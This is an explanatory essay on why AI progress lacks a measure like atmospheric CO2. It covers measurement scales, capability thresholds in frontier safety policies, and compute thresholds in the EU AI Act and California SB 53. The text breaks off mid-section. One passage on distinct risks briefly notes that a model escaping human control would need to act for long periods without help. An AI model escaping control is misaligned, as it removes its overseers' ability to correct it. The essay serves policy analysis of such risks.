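# Why AI progress has no equivalent of carbon dioxide, and which measures could warn of an approaching capability threshold

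## What carbon dioxide does for climate policy, and what an AI measure would have to do

Researchers, companies and governments use numerical measures of AI progress to follow how capable AI systems are becoming. Some track what goes into a system, such as the amount of computation used to train it, and others record what the finished system can do, such as its test scores or the length of the tasks it completes. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers promised to define the points at which the risks from their models would become intolerable. They have usually done so with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or government has said it will act. Keeping such a promise requires a way to tell how near a threshold is, so these measures now have a practical use as well.

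Climate policy has an unusually good measure in the concentration of carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air, a single physical quantity that anyone with the right instrument can measure and that physics links to warming. AI progress has no equivalent. The CO2 record still shows what a good measure does, though even this one leaves some things to convention and politics.

### The carbon dioxide record

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) publishes its carbon dioxide readings in *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6*, which defines CO2 concentration as the number of CO2 molecules divided by the number of all molecules in dry air, expressed in parts per million (ppm). Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography began the measurements in March 1958 at Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. NOAA started its own there in May 1974, and both series have continued since.

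NOAA (2024) lists an annual mean of 315.98 ppm of carbon dioxide for 1959, the first full year of measurements. Net Zero Investor, which reprints NOAA's averages, gives 427.35 ppm for 2025. That rise is more than 900 times the uncertainty on each annual mean, which is 0.12 ppm. How NOAA calculates the uncertainty matters more here than its size. Scripps and NOAA each calculate the annual means independently, and the uncertainty is the standard deviation of the differences between their results.

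Measurements from one mountain can represent the whole planet because CO2 stays in the air for a very long time and winds mix it. According to Enerdata's *WMO reports record greenhouse gas concentrations in 2025* (2026), the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) used observations from 179 stations to calculate a global mean of 426.8 ppm for 2025, about half a part per million from the Hawaiian figure. When an eruption of Mauna Loa interrupted the readings in November 2022, NOAA continued the series by measuring on Maunakea, about 21 miles to the north, until the following July.

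Open data also lets outsiders challenge experts using the same numbers. Keenan and colleagues reported in 2016 that the growth rate of CO2 paused between 2002 and 2014. Carl Rasmussen, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, checked this claim against the Mauna Loa series. In *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Growth Rate*, Rasmussen (2025) found that the ten-year average rate rose over that period from 1.98 to 2.42 ppm a year.

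### From concentration to warming

CO2 absorbs some of the heat that the Earth's surface radiates towards space. Svante Arrhenius published a quantitative account of the effect in 1896. Climate scientists express its strength as radiative forcing, the imbalance that a change in the air creates between the energy reaching the planet and the energy leaving it, in watts per square metre. For CO2 a standard approximation from the 1990s is

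$$\Delta F = 5.35\,\ln\!\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)$$

where $C_0$ is the starting concentration and $C$ the new one. Before industry the concentration had stood near 280 ppm for about 10,000 years. Going from 280 to 427 ppm multiplies it by 1.525. The natural logarithm of 1.525 is 0.422, and 5.35 times 0.422 gives about 2.3 watts per square metre.

Because the formula is logarithmic, every doubling of the carbon dioxide concentration adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, whatever the starting concentration. The formula also has no term for the year, the country or the technology. A molecule from a coal plant has the same effect as one from a forest fire, and the relation is the same now as it was in 1959.

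### Where convention and politics come in

Scientists know the size of the forcing better than they know the climate's response to it. Climate sensitivity measures that response as the warming that eventually follows a doubling of CO2. *Quantifying uncertainty about global and regional economic impacts of climate change* (2021) deliberately paired a high-sensitivity climate model, at 5.3°C, with a low-sensitivity one, at 2.5°C. The rise from 280 to 427 ppm is about 61% of a doubling on the logarithmic scale. Simple scaling therefore gives an eventual warming, from CO2 alone, of about 3.2°C in one model and 1.5°C in the other, a factor of two that remains after more than a century of work on the physics.

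Other gases also complicate the accounting. Xinhua's *Greenhouse gas levels reach record high in 2025* (2026), reporting on the WMO's annual bulletin, puts methane at 167% above its pre-industrial level and nitrous oxide at 26% above. To add emissions of different gases together, governments convert them into CO2-equivalents. Methane traps far more heat than CO2 but breaks down much sooner, so a tonne of it counts as roughly 28 tonnes of CO2 over a century and roughly 80 over twenty years. Both figures come from physics, but negotiators had to choose which period to use.

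Governments also had to choose the limit. *1.5 Degrees Was Never the End of the World* points out that the 1.5°C target began as a moral statement in climate negotiations and marks no known planetary tipping point. Reason's *There Is No 1.5°C Climate Cliff* traces its first official appearance to the last paragraph of the Copenhagen Accord, which governments hastily put together in 2009 to save a failing conference. Even a measure as good as carbon dioxide did not determine where to set the limit, but it gave everyone the same reading once governments had chosen one.

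### Who has compared AI with carbon

Several writers have applied the comparison to AI, but they disagree about what corresponds to carbon dioxide. Nardo (2023), in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, chose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The proposal was modeled on the 2°C target, which Nardo credits with giving governments a clear, measurable goal and common knowledge of each other's aims. It would have limited growth in the compute used for the largest training runs to 58% a year. However, if researchers find a method that achieves the same result with a tenth of the compute, the proposal's definition requires multiplying the compute of any model trained that way by ten. That correction can't be measured directly, and measuring carbon dioxide in the atmosphere requires nothing similar.

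In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) also chooses compute, proposing tradable compute permits modelled on Europe's carbon market. Data centres already meter, log and bill their computation, but Christoph concedes the weak point, which is that "compute is not harm."

*AI Systems of Concern* (2023) compares carbon to a set of dangerous properties, such as planning and agent-like behaviour. In this comparison, a model's overall capability is like a country's generating capacity, which does not harm the climate if the power is clean. However, there is no instrument for measuring how much a model plans, as there is for measuring carbon dioxide.

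*Dark Speculation* (2025) is more sceptical. Climate science has defined observables, such as sea level and the distribution of temperatures, and models that yield statistical predictions for most of them. With AI, it is hard even to describe the harm in advance, for example what a biological weapon designed with AI assistance would look like. Without some description of the harm, a measure has nothing definite to predict.

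### How developers make and run a model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a text. Developers build its abilities in stages.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model reads a passage and predicts the next fragment. Software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats over an enormous body of text. Pretraining loss is the model's average error on text it has not seen, so lower is better. Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that this loss falls along a predictable curve as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of data and the compute.

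The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of behaviour more likely. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes RL in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. Pretraining loss does not measure what the model learns in this stage.

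Finally, ability depends on inference, the computation a model performs when somebody uses it. The parameters no longer change, but the user or developer can still vary how much computation goes into each answer. A model can reply at once, or it can first write out pages of reasoning, try a problem several times, or work for hours as an agent that runs programs and reads the results. The same model can therefore fail a task with little computation and pass it with a lot.

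The later stages of training can add a lot of capability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, and pretraining loss alone would have shown almost none of it.

### What a capability threshold is

Companies write capability thresholds into their safety policies as commitments to add safeguards, delay release, or stop if a model can do a particular thing. These are the most common kind of threshold in such policies, according to the *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The brief acknowledges that capability is only an indirect proxy for risk, which nobody can measure directly, but argues that it is a closer proxy than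 compute.

Some thresholds are quantitative. A model crosses OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement if it brings about a generational advance, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and can sustain that pace for several months. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) singles out this threshold as unusual. It graded 12 companies on whether their thresholds were quantitative, and eight scored 10% or less.

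A more typical threshold is "meaningful uplift" to somebody trying to make a biological weapon. The worry is real, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) objects that the phrase lacks the numbers needed to enforce it consistently. Until somebody decides how much uplift is meaningful, nobody can calculate how far away the threshold is either. Rasmussen can do this for carbon dioxide by equating the 1.5°C limit with 450 ppm, subtracting today's reading and projecting the trend, which gives a date of October 2033, plus or minus 17 months. Equating 450 ppm with 1.5°C is a simplification, given the uncertainty about climate sensitivity, but it produces a forecast that can be tested against the next few years of data.

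### Six requirements

An indicator is a quantity that people measure because they think it shows how near a threshold is. The CO2 record suggests six requirements for a good one:

1. People outside the developer can check it.
2. Its units are common to all developers.
3. It has a causal tie to the threshold.
4. That tie is stable over time.
5. It gives warning in advance.
6. It is hard to game.

The list overlaps with the one in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which says that a metric for regulators should, among other things, correlate with capability and risk, be available early and be verifiable by outsiders.

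AI measures fall furthest short of carbon dioxide on outside verification. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, notes that most public figures for training compute are indirect estimates, which can be off by as much as a factor of 30, and that half the models on the chart she discusses, mostly the leading ones, have no estimate. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, urged governments to build their own capacity to measure AI, partly so that companies could not exploit the gap. Five years later, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* still started from the premise that the world cannot see inside these companies. Anthropic proposes to publish figures and let outside evaluators in. That would help a good deal, but it would be a weaker check than sampling the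 air, which anyone can do without a company's permission.

An AI measure would also need common units, because a developer can be open about a number that nobody else can use. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses and argued for using loss to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, note that OpenAI measured those losses on text from its own codebase. They can't be compared directly with a rival's losses on different text, because loss depends on the text as well as the model.

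A measure can be causally tied to ability by tracking either a cause or an effect of it. Compute helps to produce ability, and ability produces test scores, so both qualify in principle, but a number that merely rose in the same years does not. It is hard to know what tests measure, however. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, warns that it is often difficult to distinguish real capabilities from artifacts of test-taking with existing benchmarks and audits, and that their results may not carry over to real use.

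The link between pretraining compute and AI ability has weakened, which has not happened to the formula relating carbon dioxide to radiative forcing. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, and more of it reliably meant a stronger model. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, data generated by other models, and other methods that add ability without more pretraining. Their pretraining figures are still accurate, but they are a less reliable guide to a model's ability.

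Measures that are available earlier tend to have a weaker causal link to harm. A developer can know the compute for a training run before it begins and watch the loss during the run, but can test the model properly only afterwards. OpenAI's self-improvement threshold can be confirmed only later still, after several months of faster progress. Estimates of risk would come closest to what regulators care about, and *Training Compute Thresholds* calls them the ideal metric for deciding on safeguards, but also highly immature.

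A measure used for policy must be hard to game, as atmospheric CO2 is. A government can misreport its emissions, but the CO2 still reaches Mauna Loa, where it is measured. AI indicators mostly come from the companies they would restrain. Christoph expects some developers to split up their workloads to stay below a compute limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so under a limit on loss it would look weaker than it is. Loss could also mislead without any cheating. Lorica reports that Anthropic worries a limit on pretraining would push developers to get more out of RL. Every published loss could then be accurate while the models kept getting stronger.

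## Why AI capability has no natural unit

Carbon dioxide concentration is one count of molecules divided by another, so nobody had to invent a unit for it. Developers can also count some inputs to AI, such as the arithmetic operations in a training run, but they have nothing to count for capability itself. People can often agree on which of two models is more capable but have no way to settle by how much. How serious this is depends on the claim someone wants to make, and measurement theory sets out fairly precisely which numbers support which claims.

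### What different scales allow people to claim

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* traces the usual classification of scales to the psychophysicist S. S. Stevens, who published it in 1946. Stevens distinguished ordinal, interval and ratio scales, in addition to scales that only sort things into classes.

An ordinal scale gives only order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest), but the step from 3 to 4 need not be the same size as the step from 9 to 10. An interval scale, such as Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same rise as going from 20°C to 30°C, but 60°C is not twice as hot as 30°C. In kelvins, which start from absolute zero, those two temperatures are about 333 and 303, so the first is about 10% higher. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale, like metres and kilograms, because its zero means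 there is none of the quantity being measured.

Stevens distinguished the types of scale by which conversions lose no information. Multiplying inches by 2.54 to get centimetres keeps every ratio. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying and then adding 32, which preserves comparisons between gaps but changes the ratios. On an ordinal scale, any conversion that keeps the order loses no information. If a claim is true before such a conversion and false after it, the measurements don't support the claim.

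| Scale | Everyday example | Conversions that lose nothing | Claim about AI it would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Mohs hardness | Any that keeps the order | "B is better than A" |
| Interval | Celsius | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | "B to C was twice the gain of A to B" |
| Ratio | Kelvin, metres | Multiplying by a positive number | "C is twice as capable as A" |

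Stevens was cautious about test scores. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a table from 1959 that lists raw scores in the ordinal row, along with street numbers and the hardness of minerals. Standard scores, which give a result as a distance from the group's average, are in the interval row with a question mark.

Suppose a developer releases three models a year apart, and they answer 50%, 80% and 95% of the same test correctly. The developer could also report those results as odds (right answers for each wrong one) or as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, which many statistical models of test-taking use.

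| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Gain from A to B | Gain from B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 50 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 15 |
| Odds | 1 | 4 | 19 | 3 | 15 |
| Log-odds | 0 | 1.39 | 2.94 | 1.39 | 1.56 |

The yearly gain halved in percentage points, grew fivefold in odds, and barely changed in log-odds. The models rank in the same order on all three scales, and their answers give no reason to prefer one scale over another. Someone could use the first row to argue that AI progress is stalling, or the second to argue that it is accelerating.

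Lengths can be added because rods can be laid end to end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, early measurement theorists proved that if objects can be ordered and joined in a suitable way, they can be measured on a scale where addition is meaningful. Weights placed together on a pan meet this condition, as do electrical resistors connected in series. Nobody has found an equivalent operation for AI capability. Two copies of a model may complete twice as many easy tasks in an hour as one copy, but still fail at a problem that neither can solve alone.

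### From a score to what people care about

In August 2026 the researcher Gregory Lewis applied this kind of reasoning to the main measures of AI progress. Lewis starts by observing that inferring capability from a number takes two steps. The first goes from the measurement to the thing measured, for example from a score of 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test to the ability to answer questions of that sort. The second goes from that ability to what people care about, which might be mathematical talent in general or the capacity to do a mathematician's job.

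Order is preserved fairly well across both links. A pupil who scores higher than a classmate is probably better at such questions, and a pupil who is better at such questions is probably better at mathematics. Each link makes the conclusion less certain without reversing it. Lewis requires only that both correlations be positive, which is not quite enough, because if they are weak, the score can still correlate negatively with mathematical ability. A positive correlation is guaranteed only if the squares of the two correlations add up to more than 1, as they do when both exceed about 0.71. A decent test could meet that condition.

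The size of a gap is much less reliable, because it holds only if both links are close to being laws. A pupil who scores 6 is not necessarily 50% better at mathematics than one who scores 4, since the extra questions may have been easy or hard, and mathematics is more than answering questions. Sprinting is a rare case where both links hold. Somebody who runs 100 metres in half the time is twice as fast, because the stopwatch measures speed and speed is what people mean by "fast". A stopwatch works just as well on a footballer, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football, and a more exact stopwatch would not change that.

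Competitive games come closest to giving ability a real unit. Chess players have Elo ratings calculated from their results. Ignoring draws, a 400-point lead gives a player 10 to 1 odds of winning, and a lead of about 120 points gives 2 to 1 odds. The strengths behind the ratings form a ratio scale, since doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against every opponent. Being good at chess is also very nearly the same as winning at chess, so the ratings closely measure what people care about.

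Chess ratings were also useful for forecasting. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) notes that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards in the first edition of their AI textbook. By extending the line, they correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Most work has no opponent to beat, but every test can be treated as a contest, with a right answer counted as a win, and strengths calculated in the same way. The resulting scale would be a sound measure of success in contests. A model that beat another in 999 out of 1,000 programming contests would have about a thousand times its strength on this scale, but would not necessarily be a thousand times better at programming, because a small, consistent advantage can produce the same record.

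The value of an improvement also depends on the job. For an autopilot, the improvement from 99% to 99.99% reliability may matter most, and anything below 99.99% is useless. For a system that looks for scientific breakthroughs, going from no successes to one in a hundred attempts could be transformative, and later gains would matter less. No single formula could convert scores into usefulness for both.

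If Lewis is right, some of the most common questions about AI, such as whether progress is accelerating or how much capability increases with ten times the compute, have no well-defined answer. Answering them requires a scale on which equal distances represent equal amounts of capability. Lewis finds no such scale in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in the length of tasks that models complete, and considers economic measures the least bad option. Models can still be ranked under this argument. It mainly undermines statements about the speed of progress, which are the ones people most often read off charts.

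### Many abilities and many dangers

Even a perfect scale for one ability would not settle which ability to measure. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the performance of leading systems as "jagged". By early 2026 such systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, but they still struggled to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in long tasks. Lewis adds that this profile is jagged only by human standards. Human abilities would also look uneven to a bat, because people see very well but echolocate very poorly.

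The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, therefore rates AI separately on nine abilities. Each has five levels, with level 5 roughly equivalent to human performance. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems of late 2024 reached level 3 for language, creativity, vision, and knowledge, learning and memory. They reached level 2 for social interaction, problem solving, metacognition (monitoring one's own reasoning), physical manipulation and robotic intelligence.

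The same paper describes two hypothetical systems for 2030 that have the same total score but different strengths. A "narrow tool" reaches level 3 in problem solving and level 2 in metacognition, while a "simple agent" reaches level 2 in problem solving and level 3 in metacognition. Their levels in the other seven abilities are the same, so both total 23. The narrow tool is good at tasks such as proving theorems but loses track during longer work, whereas the agent can check its own progress and carry out simple computer tasks for a user. Which system is more capable, and which is more worrying, depends on the use. Adding the levels is also dubious because nothing makes a level of vision equal to a level of language.

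Different dangers also draw on different abilities. Bengio and colleagues treat biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as separate risks. Helping a novice make a pathogen takes laboratory knowledge and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. Attacking a computer network depends on finding and exploiting software flaws, while a model that escaped human control would need to act for long periods without help. A model could be close to the threshold for one of these risks and far from the thresholds for the others. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. The companies learned little from that finding about how near the same models were to any threshold for autonomy.

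Climate change has many harms too, from heatwaves to rising seas, but warming drives them all, so one number is relevant to each. An average across AI abilities doesn't drive AI's harms in this way. The average can also rise smoothly while a particular ability appears suddenly. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once users prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

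Researchers knew of the problem before the current generation of models existed. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises a workshop that brought more than 150 experts to Stanford in October 2019. Participants discussed the trade-off between using one metric and using many, and warned that results on a single metric may improve through fitting to that metric, without any real progress on the task. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no metrics existed for progress towards general machine intelligence, which had been the most common target of forecasts until then. Several have appeared since, but a new metric does not determine how to weigh one ability against another.

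### Scenarios for the climate and for AI

AI capability's lack of a unit is easiest to see when experts try to describe the future. Climate scientists have named scenarios after a physical quantity. RCP8.5 got its name because its greenhouse gases produced a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100, according to RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists. The lowest scenario in that set had a forcing of 2.6. Modellers chose the two scenarios in between to be roughly equally spaced, according to a passage from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change copied on Fandom. Equal spacing is meaningful on this scale because watts per square metre have equal steps.

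The latest climate scenarios have plain names such as "high", "medium" and "low", but each comes with quantities. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) gives net emissions from 2024 to 2100 as about 3,820 billion tonnes of CO2 in the high scenario and 2,814 billion in the medium one. Emissions in the high scenario are therefore 36% higher than in the medium one, and half those in the top scenario of the previous generation, which had about 7,600 billion tonnes. Anyone can make these comparisons, even between scenarios that different teams designed a decade apart.

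Hobbs and colleagues offer four scenarios for AI in 2030: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They consider all four plausible and assign no probabilities. They describe the scenarios mostly in words. If progress slows, for instance, AI systems are useful assistants that need clearly scoped tasks and human review of important decisions. If it continues, they can do many professional tasks that would take a person a month, provided the work is entirely digital.

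The scenarios give levels for the nine abilities and rough task lengths, but both scales stop at about the point where a government would most want a measurement. For software engineering, the length of task that AI completes at least half the time is four hours if progress stalls, two days if it slows, 24 days if it continues and more than a month if it accelerates. The projections stop at a month because Hobbs and colleagues assume that task length is no longer a useful indicator beyond that point. As a result, the "continues" and "accelerates" scenarios have the same entry for mathematics, "more than a month", although they describe very different worlds. The ability levels also run out, and in a variant with superintelligence, seven of the nine scores are "greater than 5".

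The OECD paper compares stalled AI progress to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Anybody with a record of aircraft speeds can check whether that plateau happened, but people would have to agree on what to measure before they could check for a plateau in AI.

Other AI scenarios have the same difficulty. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups five scenarios into three trajectories. In the slowest, AI outperforms people at "a minority of cognitive tasks". To test that, somebody would need to list the tasks and decide how to count them. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, plots its scenarios on a chart with the speed of AI progress on the vertical axis, but says that its dimensions are "not precisely defined". Such scenarios can still help officials prepare, but they are much less useful for finding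 out, in 2028, which one is coming true.

### How much a warning needs

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and the correlation is strong enough for a single scale to summarise much of the variation. Lewis accepts this and compares it with human intelligence, where results on very different tests are also correlated. A general score is therefore some evidence about a specific danger, since a model that is stronger overall is probably stronger at biology too. But the correlation is better evidence that a general scale exists than that equal intervals on it represent equal differences in capability. The scale also depends on the choice of tests. For example, including a batch of hard coding problems will favour models that are good at coding.

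Temperature once had no proper scale either, so AI capability's lack of one may not be permanent. Aristotle classed hotness with justice and paleness, as a quality that comes in degrees but not in equal amounts. Early thermometers relied on the expansion of liquids such as mercury, which freezes at about −39°C, and alcohol, which boils at about 78°C. Even between those temperatures, the two liquids do not expand in quite the same way. Scientists used better instruments to find problems in the theory, then used the improved theory to correct the instruments. Eventually thermodynamics supplied an absolute zero and a scale that did not depend on any particular liquid.

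Capability could follow the same path as temperature. Researchers can reset a model, test it thousands of times without tiring it, and remove parts of it to see what changes, none of which psychologists can do with people. Pretraining loss already follows regular curves that a theory might build on. Lewis takes the comparison seriously but sees two differences that make the task harder for AI. Thermometers with different liquids roughly agreed, whereas one popular AI measure rises roughly linearly and another grows exponentially. Thermometer makers also had the freezing and boiling points of water as fixed references, while benchmark designers keep replacing their tests to suit the latest models. More than a century passed between Fahrenheit's thermometer and Kelvin's absolute scale, but AI developers need to apply their thresholds now.

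Measures that warn of a capability threshold may not need a unit. A geologist can test whether a mineral is harder than glass by trying to scratch glass with it, without knowing how much harder it is. Similarly, a capability threshold is a fixed level, so deciding whether a model has crossed it requires only a reliable ranking by capability and the threshold's place in that ranking. Stretching or compressing the scale doesn't change whether the model is above the threshold. This seems to me the best answer to Lewis, though it works only if the measure tracks the ability behind the particular danger and someone has decided where to set the threshold.

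Predicting when a model will cross the threshold is harder. Suppose the threshold in the invented example is a score of 99%, and progress after model C continues at the previous year's pace. The crossing is about three months away if progress is measured in percentage points, about 13 months away in log-odds, and more than five years away in odds. Ranking models against a threshold is enough to show that one has reached it, but predicting the date also requires an assumption about the spacing between scores. A developer who can't defend such an assumption can set an easier test below the threshold and act when a model passes it, which gives some warning, though of unknown length.

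## Training compute

AI capability has no natural unit, but training compute, one of its main causes, is a count of arithmetic operations and so has a ratio scale. Governments have written compute thresholds into law. However, developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation, so the same amount of compute now produces a much stronger model than it did when legislators chose those thresholds.

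### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each usually one multiplication or addition of two numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, in FLOP per second, corresponds to the car's speed.

Researchers usually estimate the compute used in pretraining with a short formula:

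$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens, the fragments of text that the model reads. Predicting a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, which brings the total to about six for each token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for them $N$ counts only the parameters in use.

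The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

*Scaling laws as governance clocks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a training compute of about $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, so Llama 3.1 used about 120 times as much.

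Compute can also be estimated from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform $3.12 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, or about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ in a week at full speed. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and in large training runs they typically reach 35–50% of their top speed. At 40%, training Llama 3.1 would have taken 20,000 A100s about 25 weeks (Meta used faster chips). An outsider who knew the number of chips and the length of the run could estimate the compute fairly accurately, but companies rarely publish either.

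The formula covers only pretraining, and nobody has settled which other operations should count, so two developers could honestly report different totals for the same model. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for leaving out later stages because they used little compute, usually about 1% of the pretraining total, and because other companies often fine-tune a model many times, which would mean measuring it repeatedly. The recitals of the EU's AI Act include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California counts pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

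### Why regulators chose it

Compute appealed to regulators mainly because a developer can calculate it before training starts, from the planned size of the model and the amount of data. Cloud companies that rent out the chips could also confirm the figure without seeing the model's design or data.

Compute also correlates with ability, at least among models built with similar methods, because models with lower pretraining loss tend to do better on practical tasks. Particular skills can still improve abruptly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes early versions of GPT-3 that scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, until performance jumped at around $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. No one could have predicted that jump from the amount of compute alone.

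Compute is also expensive, so universities and small companies stay below a high threshold. A developer can't easily evade the threshold by using less compute, because a smaller run with the same methods produces a weaker model. Heim and Koessler recognised that better methods would make evasion easier, but expected this to happen gradually.

### The thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, was the first legal instrument to contain a compute threshold. It set the threshold at $10^{26}$ operations, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The European Union set its threshold at $10^{25}$ in 2024. California's governor vetoed a bill with a compute threshold that year, but Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law in 2025.

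| Law | Threshold (operations) | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | $10^{26}$ | Telling the government about training plans, reporting security measures, sharing safety test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | Notifying the European Commission, testing the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity | In force; these duties began in August 2025 |
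| California SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | A transparency report; for large developers, also a published safety framework | In force since January 2026 |

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it crosses the threshold. The provider can contest this, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. In California, most duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but the bill does not prescribe a standard for doing so. An analysis by the California Assembly describes catastrophic risks as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

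SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, according to the National Law Review. In November 2026 a state review recommended mandatory safety standards, independent testing and a power to order dangerous models shut down, as described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

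The choice of threshold makes a large difference. Training Llama 3.1 took $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is nearly four times the European threshold but well under half the Californian one.

### Starting scrutiny or deciding its outcome

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as an initial filter that picks out models for a closer look. Tests of a model's abilities and an assessment of its risks would then determine which safeguards it needs. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model. The regulator could also require some precautions immediately, provided it could lift them if the test results were reassuring. They think most rules about AI should not depend on compute at all.

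Cohere, a Canadian company that develops language models and so has a commercial interest in the matter, objected that compute is too weak a measure even for this. Its paper *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) contrasts compute thresholds with those that doctors use for low birth weight and aviation authorities use for obstacles near airports, where good evidence ties the measurement directly to harm. AI involves two uncertain steps, from compute to capability and from capability to risk. Cleaner data or a better design can raise capability without more compute, and risk also depends on what the data contains, where people use the model and what safety work the developer has done.

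Cohere's most striking evidence is a set of small models that beat large ones, but comparing models by size overstates the case because the threshold applies to compute. Meta's Llama-3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters to Llama's 8 billion. Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion, so the formula gives roughly $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for Llama and $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for Falcon. Llama was 22 times smaller but used only about five times less compute. Ranking the two by compute would still put the weaker model well ahead.

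Cohere also thought that probably no existing model met the thresholds, so rules based on them would overlook present dangers. It may have been right about the American threshold, but the largest Llama 3.1 model, released the same month as Cohere's paper, was already far above the European one. Cohere's other worries were that developers would game the thresholds and that regulators would spend their effort on large models that were no more dangerous than smaller ones.

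When a compute threshold used as a filter flags a harmless model, the developer pays for some tests and the model passes them. Missing a dangerous model is much more serious, because the law may never require anyone to examine a model below the threshold. Heim and Koessler's proposal therefore handles many of Cohere's examples well, but it depends on dangerous models not falling below the threshold.

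### How the link to ability breaks

Better algorithms are the most obvious way for a model to stay below a compute threshold. Removing duplicate documents from the training data, for example, reduces the operations spent on text the model has already seen. A mixture of experts can hold more knowledge than a model trained with the same compute that uses all its parameters on every token, because it uses only a fraction of its own. With such methods, a developer can train an equally capable model with fewer operations, or a more capable one with the same number.

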